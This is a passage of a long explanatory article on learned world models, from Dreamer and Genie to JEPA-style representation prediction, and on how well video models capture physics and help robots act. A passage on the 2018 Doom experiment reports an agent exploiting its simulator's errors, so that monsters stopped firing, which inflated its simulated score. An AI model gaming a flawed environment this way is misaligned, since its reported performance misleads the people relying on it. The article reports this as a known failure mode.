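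Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 system had all four parts. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, the Google DeepMind researcher Jack Parker-Holder calls it the first world model that anyone trained on images. For the shooting game Doom, the encoder turned a frame of 64 × 64 pixels into 64 numbers. Its loss was the difference between the original frame and the decoded one, plus a penalty that kept the numbers close to a standard bell curve. The dynamics model had a separate loss:

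−ln p(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t, h_t)

Here z is the representation, a is the action and h is a summary of earlier frames. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to what happens next. Because the game is partly random, the model predicted a range of possible next states instead of a single one. The agent was a very small network that learned to play Doom using only these predictions.

Because the encoder was trained separately, it did not learn which details mattered. It reproduced the brick pattern on Doom's walls, but in a racing game it lost some of the tiles that made up the road.

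Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained the encoder and the dynamics model together in a series of agents called Dreamer. In simplified form, the loss of the first three versions was

L = image error + reward error + mismatch

The mismatch is the difference between the representation the encoder computes from a new frame and the one the dynamics model predicted before the frame arrived. Reducing it improves the predictions and pushes the encoder towards information that the dynamics model can predict. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which describes DreamerV3, the agent's success depended mostly on learning to predict the world rather than on learning from rewards.

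Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe a much larger version, Dreamer 4, with 2 billion parameters. It trains the encoder first, by hiding up to 90% of each frame and having the decoder restore it. The dynamics model then learns by removing noise. Training mixes each representation with random noise,

z̃ = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × z

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). The network receives z̃, the earlier frames and the actions, and produces an estimate ẑ of the clean representation. Its basic loss is

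(0.9τ + 0.1) × |ẑ − z|²

The weight in brackets reduces the influence of very noisy examples, which teach the network little more than what an average frame looks like.

Dreamer 4 generates each new frame by starting with noise and removing it in steps. Ordinary models of this type need 64 steps or more, but Dreamer 4 needs only four because it learns to take one long step that has the same effect as two short ones. It can produce 21 frames a second on a single chip, which is fast enough for a person to play in the world it generates.

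Errors can build up because each predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next. Many video models predict the direction from a noisy representation of a frame to the clean one, which involves a lot of fine detail. Hafner and colleagues found that small mistakes in this detail accumulated over long videos, so they had the network predict the clean representation instead. This reduced a measure of the difference between generated and real video from 124 to 57.

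### Diamonds in Minecraft

To find a diamond in the game Minecraft, a player has to gather materials, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The third version of Dreamer was the first program to find diamonds without any human examples, but it practised in the game for 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours. It also received a list of the items it was carrying and used simplified commands to make tools.

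Dreamer 4 had to learn the same task without playing the game. Its only data was 2,541 hours of play by contractors, recorded with every key press, mouse movement and important event. The dynamics model first learned to predict these recordings. The team then trained it to predict what a player would do next and whether that would complete one of 20 smaller tasks. Finally, the agent practised inside the model's predictions, where reinforcement learning made it more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected.

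The agent needed the smaller tasks because it could not have learned the whole route from a single reward at the end. In training, a reward loses 0.3% of its value for each step of delay, so a reward 50 seconds away counts for about 5% of its full value, and one 20 minutes away counts for almost nothing. During the test, the team gave it the tasks in a fixed order, so it did not have to work out the plan itself.

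In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. It found diamonds in 0.7% of games, making it the first agent to do so after training only on recordings. With only seven successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.4%.

The iron pickaxe allows a better comparison. Hafner and colleagues also trained an agent to copy the contractors using Gemma 3, a Google model that had learned from far more text and images. That agent made the iron pickaxe in 11% of games. An agent that copied the contractors using Dreamer 4's representations did better, even before it practised inside the model. This supports the view that predicting video teaches something useful for action, although Dreamer 4 had the advantage of learning from video of the game itself.

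A human player also attempted 16 tasks inside the predicted game, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. In Oasis, the best earlier model, the player completed five, partly because the model would add large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks. Dreamer 4 still had a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in its inventory sometimes changed without reason.

### How many actions must someone record?

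All the video that trained the diamond agent came with a record of the player's actions, which ordinary video lacks. People upload 2,541 hours of video to YouTube about every five minutes, but a clip of someone catching a glass doesn't include the signals that moved the hand. The fourth premise of the data paradox concerns this missing action data.

In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues tested how much action data a model needs. They trained Dreamer 4 on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the actions for only some of those hours. They scored its predictions on a scale where 0% is a model trained with no actions and 100% is a model trained with all of them.

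| Hours with recorded actions | Accuracy of individual pixels | Accuracy of image structure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |
| 2,541 | 100% | 100% |

With actions for only 4% of the video, the model did almost as well as with actions for all of it. Another version received actions only for video of the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape of forests and oceans. Its video of the two other regions, which have different scenery, blocks and items, came without actions. It still achieved 76% and 80% on the two measures in those regions. When the team left out the video of one region, the predictions there were poor. The model therefore learned what a region looks like from video alone, and used what it had learned about the controls in the Overworld to make predictions there.

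These results weaken the fourth premise, since plentiful video could supply most of the knowledge and a small set of recorded actions the rest. But Minecraft is a favourable case because every player has the same controls and sees the game from the same viewpoint, while web video shows many different bodies filmed from all sides. The test also covered only 16 frames at a time, or 0.8 seconds of play, and no one trained an agent to obtain diamonds with the smaller set of recorded actions.

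OpenAI had earlier tried to infer the actions missing from online video. For its Minecraft agent VPT, it used about 2,500 hours of contractor play to train a network that guessed the key presses in 270,000 hours of YouTube video. Guessing an action is easier than choosing a good one because the network can use the frames that came afterwards. Yet VPT rarely got beyond making sticks when trained only on recordings. A newer agent that only copied the contractors did better with about a hundredth of the data, so the extra video was less useful than its quantity suggested.

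### Genie's substitute for an action

Google DeepMind's first Genie, from early 2024, learned to generate interactive worlds from video without any recorded actions, according to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026). During training, one network received the frames so far and the next frame, and summarized the change as one of eight codes. A second network learned to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and the code.

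A choice among eight codes carries at most three bits, too few to store a frame in Genie's format of 160 × 90 pixels, which takes up about 346,000 bits uncompressed. Training therefore favours whichever three bits best explain what changed between frames. In a platform game, the earlier frames reveal nearly everything about the next one except which button the player pressed, so the codes came to mean things like "move left" or "jump". After training, a person could play the game by choosing the codes.

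An agent that uses such codes in a real game still needs a way to translate them into button presses. In the game CoinRun, an agent trained with codes matched one trained with the true actions after seeing about 200 labelled examples.

Real scenes are harder because a code describes only visible change. Two hands can hold a wet glass in the same position while one grips twice as hard, and the frames look identical until the glass slips or cracks. A code for "hand moves towards glass" also leaves out whether the person means to catch it or push it. If someone off-screen bumps the table, the code has to include the effect of the bump, and nothing in the training separates that from the effect of the hand. When the camera moves, its motion may take up most of the code's capacity.

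A code can stand for an outcome instead of an action. Suppose a nudge tips a glass over three times in ten. The network that chooses the code receives the next frame as input, so it can reduce its loss by using one code for nudges that tip the glass and another for nudges that don't. A user who picks the first code will see the glass fall, but won't learn how likely that was. Such a model can produce convincing video but isn't reliable for planning.

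### Genie, Cosmos and Marble

It is unclear whether the later versions of Genie still rely on inferred codes. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* (2024) reports that DeepMind said little about how it trained Genie 2 beyond mentioning a large collection of video. The public record is clearer about what the large systems can do:

| System | Released | Output | How long a world lasts | Access |
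|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | Playable 3D video | Up to 60 seconds, usually 10–20 | Not public |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | 720p, 24 frames a second | 60 seconds for subscribers at first, 3 minutes since November 2026 | Testers, then subscribers |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | 720p, 24 frames a second, with sound | About 1 minute to "a few minutes" | Testers, then subscribers and developers |
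| NVIDIA Cosmos, first version | January 2025 | About 720p, 24 frames a second | Clips of about 5 seconds | Free to download |
| World Labs' Marble | November 2025 | A stored 3D scene | No limit | Public |

The range for Genie 4 comes from conflicting accounts. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page says the model supports a few minutes of continuous interaction. In October 2026, The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* put the limit at two minutes. A month later, Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) reported about one minute and noted that people who want to explore for longer can use Genie 3. Genie 4 looks more realistic than Genie 3 and has sound, but it doesn't let users stay in a world for longer.

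The models' memory has improved since 2024. When Google DeepMind announced Genie 2, Oasis still had trouble keeping the layout of its Minecraft levels consistent, while Genie 2 could redraw places that had gone out of view. heise online's *Genie 3* describes a demonstration of that model in which a character paints a wall, turns away, and turns back to find the paint still there. But TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds* reports that Google, in a 2026 talk to game developers, estimated that the model's worlds stay consistent for around a minute before the graphics break down. Google DeepMind says details and objects in Genie 4 can also drift, particularly in long sessions or after several edits.

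Marble avoids the problem by building the scene once and storing its shape, so a user who leaves a room and comes back finds the same room. But nothing in the scene responds to the user, who can look at a glass on a table from every side but can't knock it off. Marble therefore does not predict the effects of actions in the sense that planning requires.

NVIDIA designed Cosmos as a starting point for companies that build robots and cars. It trained the first version on about 20 million hours of video, and a company can train the model further on its own recordings, including recorded actions. As in the Minecraft experiment, general video provides most of the knowledge, and a smaller set of recordings links that knowledge to a particular machine.

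Genie accepts a limited range of actions. Hafner and colleagues could not compare Dreamer 4 with Genie 3 because Genie 3 offered only camera movements and a single general-purpose "interact" button. Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* describes keyboard controls combined with typed instructions that can change the weather or add objects. Google recommends Genie 4 for several uses, including training robots and other agents.

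In one robotics experiment, the language model Gemini 4 Argon broke a task into steps and passed them to Genie 4 as captions while the scene was running. Mynavi News says the demonstration showed Apollo, a humanoid robot, playing draughts. But a caption such as "the robot picks up the piece" describes a result, which Genie 4 can draw without predicting which motor commands would produce it or how often those commands would fail.

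The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that Waymo, Google's sister company, adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a simulator for self-driving cars.

### Practice where real trials are costly

In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Sherry Yang (2026) of New York University argues that simulators of this kind could extend reinforcement learning's progress in games, mathematics and programming to other fields. Yang attributes the slower progress in robotics, science and machine-learning research mainly to the time and resources each attempt takes. A robot can move only as fast as its motors allow, training a model can take days, and a laboratory result can take months.

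Slow results cause a further problem. While an agent waits to find out whether an action worked, training on other results continues to change it. The usual algorithms correct for this by weighting each result by

probability of the action now ÷ probability of the action when the agent took it

If each update raises the probability of an action by 5%, this ratio is about 1.6 after ten updates and about 130 after a hundred. A few old results then dominate training, or the algorithm caps their weight and learns almost nothing from them.

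Yang considers the alternatives inadequate. Human demonstrations are expensive, and agents that copy them often fail in unfamiliar situations. Algorithms that learn directly from old recordings can be unstable, and have to use conservative estimates of the value of actions the recordings don't contain. Engineers can write a simulator by hand, but its images and physics differ from those of the real world. Yang proposes that an agent should instead practise mostly in a learned simulator, and act in the real world only to test itself and collect data. That data would improve both the simulator and the agent.

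The proposal also covers digital work. Each attempt at a computer task takes only seconds, but an agent that learns by trial and error on someone's live account could move money or delete files. It could make those mistakes safely in a model that predicts how the account would respond. Yang also wants the simulator to predict the reward and cost of each action, so an agent could try quick options before committing to one that takes hours.

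This would ease the data paradox only if each real trial could support many simulated ones. Yang gives no general estimate of how many. The number depends on how long the simulator stays accurate once the agent behaves in ways the original data didn't cover.

### Learning the simulator's mistakes

An agent that practises in a flawed simulator may become very good at "solving problems that don't exist outside the simulation," as TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* puts it. Ha and Schmidhuber saw this happen in 2018 with an agent that had to dodge fireballs in Doom for as long as possible. In the simulation, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all. It survived for an average of 2,086 steps there but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than an agent that moved at random.

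Even random errors can cause this, because an agent searches for whatever looks best. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans that would each score 50 points in reality, and the simulator misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. The plan that looks best will appear to score about 82, or about 99 if the agent compares a million such plans. More practice in the same simulator can therefore make the agent more confident without improving its real performance.

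Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the simulation more random, so that no trick could depend on one precise prediction. With a suitable amount of randomness, the agent survived for 918 steps in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game. But randomness also makes the game harder, and beyond that amount the agent learned less.

Dreamer 4 uses several other safeguards. Each practice run starts from a moment in the recordings, and a penalty discourages the agent from behaving very differently from the human players. The dynamics model receives slightly noisy versions of earlier frames, which makes it less sensitive to its own small errors. It also learns from ordinary play, because training only on successes would have made its predictions too optimistic. It never receives the agent's current task. Otherwise it might learn that players trying to get wood usually succeed, and predict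 success whatever the agent does.

The penalty for unusual behaviour keeps the agent in situations that the simulator predicts well, but it also makes the agent less likely to discover a method much better than human play. For a robot to learn to handle wet glasses this way, the recordings would need to include grips close to the right one.

Real trials can correct errors in the simulator that recordings cannot. If a robot learns a grip in simulation and then drops a real glass, the failure shows where the prediction was wrong. Richard Sutton's Dyna system combined real and simulated practice this way in 1991, and Yang's proposal extends it to models that cover many tasks. Dreamer 4 received no such corrections, and Hafner and colleagues suggest adding a small amount of real practice as a next step.

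## World models that predict abstract representations

Dreamer 4 predicts a representation of the next frame instead of the frame itself. But it learned to make representations by restoring hidden parts of images, so the representations had to keep most of what was in each image. JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, drops this requirement because it never has to turn a representation back into an image. Its representations can therefore leave out unpredictable details. However, the network can also learn to leave out everything, and much of the research on JEPA is about preventing that.

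Before JEPA, some systems already planned without predicting pixels. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the example of MuZero, which planned with a learned model that predicted only quantities relevant to planning. JEPA, by contrast, aims to learn from ordinary video before anyone has chosen a task.

### The leaves on the tree

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can predict the path of a moving object but not the exact position of each leaf on a tree. Suppose a camera films a glass sliding across a garden table, and the glass fills 1% of the picture while the leaves behind it fill 40%. A loss that counts all pixels equally then gives the leaves forty times as much weight as the glass.

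A network that has to give one answer does best by predicting the average of all the positions the leaves might take, which is a green blur. Video generators such as Dreamer 4 avoid the blur by producing one plausible arrangement of leaves, but they still use computing power to generate it. A planner has to repeat this computation for every action it considers. *QQWorld* (2026) also criticizes pixel prediction for the computation it requires, though it accepts that pixels give a network a lot to learn from.

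JEPA has an encoder, f, and a predictor, g, but no decoder. In its basic form, the loss is

|g(f(x), a) − f(x⁺)|²

where x is the present frame, a is the action and x⁺ is the next frame. It is the squared distance between the predicted representation of the next frame and the actual one. When a video has no recorded actions, developers can hide part of it and tell the predictor where the hidden part is.

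### How a network can win by learning nothing

Suppose the encoder describes the garden scene with two numbers, one for the position of the glass and one for the leaves, each with a variance of 1. The predictor estimates the glass's position with a mean squared error of 0.01. For the leaves, it can only guess the average, which gives an error of 1, so the total loss is 1.01. If the encoder stops recording the leaves, the loss drops to 0.01. LeCun wants the encoder to leave out unpredictable details in this way.

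But the loss can fall further if the encoder halves the scale of the remaining number, which reduces the squared error to 0.0025. If the encoder gives every frame the same representation, the predictor only has to output that constant, and the loss is zero. This is called representation collapse. A network can also collapse partly, so that the hundreds of numbers in its representation vary in only a few independent ways.

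A model that predicts pixels can't collapse in this way because its target, the next frame, is fixed. *VPFlow* (2026) reports collapse in a planner that had no protection against it. On a task with a single cube, the prediction error fell almost to zero, but the agent never reached its goal.

### Keeping the features varied

One remedy is to compute the target with a second encoder that changes slowly. After each training step, its parameters, θ′, move slightly towards those of the main encoder, θ:

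θ′ ← mθ′ + (1 − m)θ

If m is 0.999, for example, the second encoder takes about 700 steps to move halfway towards a fixed set of parameters. Training adjusts the main encoder and the predictor but cannot directly change the target to make it easier to predict. V-JEPA 2 uses this method.

The loss doesn't rule out collapse, because a constant representation would still give a loss of zero. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) notes that researchers have only a limited theoretical understanding of why the method works. Progress is also hard to measure. *OmniRAS* (2026), which applies V-JEPA to surgical video, warns that the loss can fall without the representation becoming more useful, so developers have to test the representation on separate tasks.

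VICReg, a method from 2022, penalises collapse directly. For each feature, meaning each number in the representation, it adds a penalty of

max(0, 1 − standard deviation)

In the garden example, halving the scale of the glass's position reduces prediction error by 0.0075 but adds a penalty of 0.5. Another penalty discourages features from duplicating one another. An earlier world model called PLDM extended VICReg to video and had seven terms in its loss, with six weights to balance them. Trying every combination of ten values per weight would take a million training runs. Maes and colleagues tried 256 combinations when they used PLDM for comparison.

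Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replace these penalties with a single target for the distribution of representations, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. They argue this is the best choice when nobody knows what the representation will be used for. If someone later fits a linear formula to the features, the error in its coefficients is proportional to the sum of 1/variance over the features. Two uncorrelated features that each have a variance of 1 give a sum of 2, while variances of 1.9 and 0.1 give 10.5 with the same total variance.

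It is hard to check the shape of a distribution in hundreds of dimensions. LeJEPA instead projects the representations onto random lines and compares each projection with an ordinary bell curve. By a theorem from 1936, if every such projection matches, the whole distribution does too. The loss then has only one weight, λ, as *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) sets out:

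L = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × mismatch with the bell curve

A simple classifier trained on LeJEPA's features classified 79% of ImageNet photographs correctly. *LeVJEPA* (2026) proposes a similar simplification for training on video.

The bell curve may be a stricter target than necessary. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) found that LeJEPA doesn't reach it in practice. In a true bell curve of this kind, the length of a representation is independent of its direction, but the prediction loss ties the two together. Das and Chaudhari instead prescribed separate distributions for length and direction, without requiring the two to be independent. Their version matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer passes over the data and finished 1.8 percentage points higher. This casts doubt on LeJEPA's claim to have found the ideal distribution,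 though not on the case for preventing collapse.

### A million hours of video

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 at Meta on more than a million hours of online video and a million photographs. They cut each clip into small patches, hid some of them, and trained a billion-parameter encoder to help predict the representations of the hidden patches. The loss measured the absolute difference between the predicted and target representations.

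At this scale, the quality of the video mattered at least as much as its quantity. For a smaller version of the model, increasing the collection from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1 percentage point. In a separate test on YouTube video alone, using only relevant scenes instead of all the footage added 1.4 points. Tripling the size of the model added 1.5 points.

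The finished encoder was especially good at recognising movement. A classifier trained on its features scored 77.3% on a test of recognising what people do to objects with their hands, compared with 50.7% for DINOv2, a strong encoder trained on still images. In another test, V-JEPA 2 had to predict the next action from kitchen video that stopped one second before the action began. The right action was among its five best guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action. The best earlier system, which used an 8-billion-parameter language model, reached 27.6%. V-JEPA 2's accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

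At this stage the model could fill in missing video but could not predict what a robot's action would do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. They call these recordings unlabelled because they have no labels for the task or whether it succeeded. The recordings do include the arm's position in every frame, and the team calculated each action from the change between frames. An action consists of seven numbers: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

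Recordings with actions made up less than 1/16,000 of the video. The result isn't directly comparable with Dreamer 4's in Minecraft, but both suggest that models can learn a lot from a little action data.

### Planning towards a picture

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the result. The encoder converts this picture and the current camera image into representations. The planner then

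1. draws 800 random actions from a bell curve,
2. predicts the representation that would follow each action,
3. keeps the actions whose predictions are closest to the representation of the goal,
4. moves the bell curve towards those actions and narrows it, and
5. repeats the process ten times.

The robot performs the chosen action, which can move its hand by up to about 13 centimetres, and the planner starts again from a new camera image.

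Assran and colleagues tested this system, V-JEPA 2-AC, on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training recordings. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to copy demonstrations. Octo was trained on more than a million recordings, while V-JEPA 2-AC used 23,000. In the second laboratory, they also ran the same kind of planner with NVIDIA's Cosmos, which they had trained further on robot recordings.

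| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | – | – |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | – | – |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

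Each laboratory ran only ten trials per task. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%. The gap between eight successes and none for placing the cup is still too large to be chance, but the two planners tied at grasping the box.

Choosing an action took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and 4 minutes with Cosmos on the same type of chip. V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated 8,000 possible actions in its 16 seconds, while Cosmos evaluated only 800 in its 4 minutes. V-JEPA 2-AC was therefore 150 times faster per action, taking 2 milliseconds compared with 300 for Cosmos.

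This is good evidence that predicting representations reduces the computation needed for planning. It is weaker evidence that doing so leads to better decisions, because the systems differed in much more than what they predicted. Cosmos had 7 billion parameters, had trained on far more video, and could compare only a tenth as many actions. Assran and colleagues also had to adapt it for the task, and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it.

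The planner looked only one action ahead. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The system worked towards the first picture for four steps, the second for ten and the picture of the final goal for four. People therefore did the long-range planning. LeCun's own example of planning, a trip from his office to Paris, requires a system to find such intermediate goals itself.

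The system was also sensitive to the camera's position. It had to work out from the image which way the arm would move, often without seeing the arm's base. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked for all the experiments.

### Smaller models and actions in words

Maes and colleagues, including LeCun, showed with LeWorldModel that a JEPA world model can be much smaller. The model has 15 million parameters and can train on a single chip in a few hours. It learns its encoder and predictor together, using LeJEPA's bell-curve penalty to prevent collapse, and reduces each frame to 192 numbers. LeCun co-wrote the paper at New York University, not at AMI Labs.

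In Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, LeWorldModel succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 92% for DINO-WM, which uses the frozen DINOv2 encoder, and 78% for PLDM. LeWorldModel planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It did worse than both in the simplest test, in which a dot moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that such a simple scene has too little variety for its representations to match a bell curve with so many dimensions.

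LeWorldModel's recordings included the action taken at every step, and its goals were only 25 steps away. It therefore needs less computing power than V-JEPA 2, but it doesn't show how to learn from video without recorded actions.

*LaLa-World* (Song, Gu et al., 2026) uses language to combine data that includes recorded actions with data that doesn't. Different robots record their actions in different formats, so the same pair of numbers might mean a distance for one robot and a force for another. The researchers turned the numbers into phrases such as "move 2 left and 4 up". For data without recorded actions, they added ordinary videos with captions and pairs of edited images with instructions. A small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, takes the phrase as input and predicts the next representation.

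A single LaLa-World predictor averaged 72.1% on five simulated tasks, compared with 64.6% for the best earlier JEPA models, which were trained separately for each environment. Adding the captioned videos and images improved its planning further. This suggests another way to use internet video to help models act, though captions have the same limits here as for Genie 4. LaLa-World also blurs the division between LeCun's approach and language models, since its predictor is a language model.

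### What a representation leaves out

The main objection to JEPA is that nobody can know in advance which details will matter. A crack in a glass may be impossible to predict when that part of the image is hidden, so V-JEPA's training does little to make the encoder record it. But a robot about to pick up the glass needs that information. Assran and colleagues accept that their planner can use only what the encoder has kept.

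LeWorldModel has gaps of this kind. In a simulated task with a cube, a probe could recover the cube's position almost perfectly from the representation, with a correlation of 0.999. For the cube's rotation about the vertical axis, the correlation was only 0.16. The model's prediction error also rose sharply when an object jumped to a new place, but did not rise significantly when the object changed colour. Insensitivity to colour could help a model ignore changes in lighting, but it would be a problem for a robot that has to fetch a red cup.

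Some of the lost detail can be recovered. DINO-WM's encoder had learned from about 124 million images, and a probe could predict the rotation of the robot's hand from the encoder's representations with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.21 for LeWorldModel. V-JEPA 2.1, a 2026 version of Meta's model, also applies a training loss to the patches that remain visible. According to *Human-JEPA* (2026), this extra loss gives the model its detailed local features.

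*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees with LeCun that reproducing exact pixels shouldn't be the final goal, but argues that reconstruction is useful for finding out what a representation has lost. Developers can run this check without training the world model itself to reproduce pixels. Maes and colleagues trained a separate decoder to turn LeWorldModel's predictions into images. In those images, the cube moved correctly but the angle of the robot's hand drifted. The check works only for details that a person thinks to look for.

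Leaving out details such as leaves also doesn't remove uncertainty about things that matter. For example, a nudge might tip a glass over three times in ten. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts a single outcome, and its loss uses absolute differences, which favours the median. Here the median is a standing glass, so the planner would treat the nudge as safe. A squared loss would favour a mixture of a standing glass and a fallen one. LeCun's original design included a variable for such unknowns. *VJEPA* (2026), a variational version of the method, predicts a distribution of future representations instead.

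A low prediction error doesn't guarantee good plans. *VPFlow* found that training a model to match future representations more closely could make its planning worse. It got better results by training the model to predict value, an estimate of how promising a state is for reaching the goal. But this ties the model more closely to the task, and much of JEPA's appeal is that it can learn before anyone has chosen a task.

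These models are also limited by taking their goals as pictures. A photograph can show where a glass should end up, but not that the robot mustn't spill the water on the way. LaLa-World describes actions in words, but its planner still measures the distance to a picture of the goal. Assran and colleagues suggest connecting such models to language models so that people can state goals in words.

Long plans are difficult for any world model that feeds its predictions back into itself, with or without pixels. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, prove a limit on how much worse a JEPA plan can be than the best one:

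shortfall ≤ 2 × T × c × √R

Here T is the number of steps, R is a measure of the model's training error and c depends on the environment. To keep the same guarantee for a plan twice as long, the model needs a quarter of the training error. The proof assumes that each action has only one possible result, so it doesn't cover the glass that sometimes tips over.

### Comparisons on equal terms

A fair test of the two approaches would change only what the model has to predict. Maes and colleagues came close by adding a pixel-reconstruction loss to LeWorldModel. Its success rate on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the rate varied by several points between training runs and the test used only 50 starting positions, but there is no evidence here that reconstructing pixels helped.

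Cui and colleagues also compared the two targets and found that predicting representations worked better when the images contained unpredictable noise and when the planning task was difficult. Their theory suggests that the best target depends on how much data is available. A network can learn to predict a smaller representation from fewer examples, but a smaller representation is more likely to omit something important. Predicting the full input loses nothing but needs the most data. If action data is as scarce as the fourth premise of the data paradox holds, this trade-off favours JEPA.

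Song and colleagues compared LaLa-World with a video-generation model that used the same training data, language descriptions and visual encoder. LaLa-World took a sixth of the resources to train and planned 13.9 times faster. In the paper's abstract, they describe the two models' planning performance as comparable, but in the introduction they write that LaLa-World did better. Because both models used the same encoder, the comparison is better evidence about how to predict a representation than about whether the encoder should learn from pixels.

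In the same study, the choice of target looks less important than the encoder's earlier training. Song and colleagues retrained several older world models on the same simulated data and tested them with the same planner. DreamerV3, which learns by reconstructing images, averaged 30.2%, and LeWorldModel, a JEPA trained from scratch, averaged 28.1%. DINO-WM, which also predicts representations but starts with an encoder trained on a vast collection of images, averaged 62.3%. LeWorldModel had no advantage over DreamerV3, even though DreamerV3 normally learns from rewards too and had none here. The models with pretrained encoders did about twice as well as either.

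The two approaches can also be combined. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared encoders that reconstructed images equally well but were trained on different prediction tasks. Video models built on the encoder trained to predict representations made the fewest visible errors, especially when they had little computing time for each frame. Encoders can thus learn features that are easier to predict and still keep enough detail to reconstruct the scene.

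## Do learned world models get physics right and help robots act?

Video models reproduce familiar motion well, but the motion in their videos often stays the same when the physical conditions change. Even so, in trials by Nvidia, a robot built on a video model got about twice as far with its tasks in unfamiliar places as robots built on models of still images and text. Video models can help robots despite their errors because a robot's camera shows the real result of each movement a moment later, whereas a generated video continues from its own mistakes.

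### Balls outside the training range

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a video model learns laws of motion or only imitates its training videos. The researchers trained models from scratch on simple two-dimensional simulations, such as a ball crossing the screen at constant speed. The model generated the rest of a video from its first three frames, and the researchers measured the ball's speed in the generated frames.

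After training on 3 million videos, a model with 310 million parameters had an average speed error of 0.012 on new videos within the trained range of speeds and sizes. Measurement alone introduced an error of 0.010, so the model was almost perfect within that range. Outside it, the error was 0.427. For scale, the balls in related tests moved at speeds of 1 to 4. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A smaller model's errors there were 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, respectively.

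The models seemed to copy the nearest training example. One trained only on fast balls made slow balls speed up. When its training videos also included mirror images, a slow ball sometimes turned round and went the other way. Another model, trained only on red balls and blue squares, turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests.

The models did better with gaps inside the trained range than with cases beyond it. When the training videos left out a wide band of middle speeds, the generated balls drifted towards the slow or fast speeds in those videos. With a narrower gap, the balls usually kept the right speed.

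More data helped a lot with new combinations of familiar objects. In a second simulation, a red ball and four other objects, chosen from eight kinds such as jars and bars, fell and collided. The team kept 10 of the 70 possible combinations for testing. When the model had trained on 6 combinations, people judged 67% of the test videos it generated physically implausible. That fell to 18% with 30 combinations and 10% with 60.

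Kang and colleagues credit the variety of combinations, but the number of training videos also rose tenfold, so the experiment doesn't separate variety from quantity. The models were also tiny by current standards. Web video covers far more situations than the simulations did, so fewer real cases should fall outside its range, but the experiments don't show how a model trained on web video would handle those cases.

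### Filming the same experiment twice

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested large commercial and research models on footage they filmed of 66 experiments, including a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. Each model receives a description of the scene and either up to three seconds of video or only its last frame, and has to generate the next five seconds.

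Three of the four measures in their benchmark, Physics-IQ, compare where things move. The simplest is

overlap = area that moves in both videos ÷ area that moves in either

The other two also measure when or how much things move, and the fourth compares pixels. Real experiments never repeat exactly, so the team filmed each one twice and scaled the combined score so that the second take gets 100. The overlap between the two takes is only 0.68.

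The best of the eight models, a version of VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. When the team asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the generated video out of a pair, it was right 56% of the time for Sora and 77% for VideoPoet. Sora lost points partly because it cut to new camera angles, which has little to do with physics.

Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy across the eight models. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. They also didn't report a human score for comparison. A score of 100 means a model is as accurate as repeating the experiment, and people may not be able to predict that accurately.

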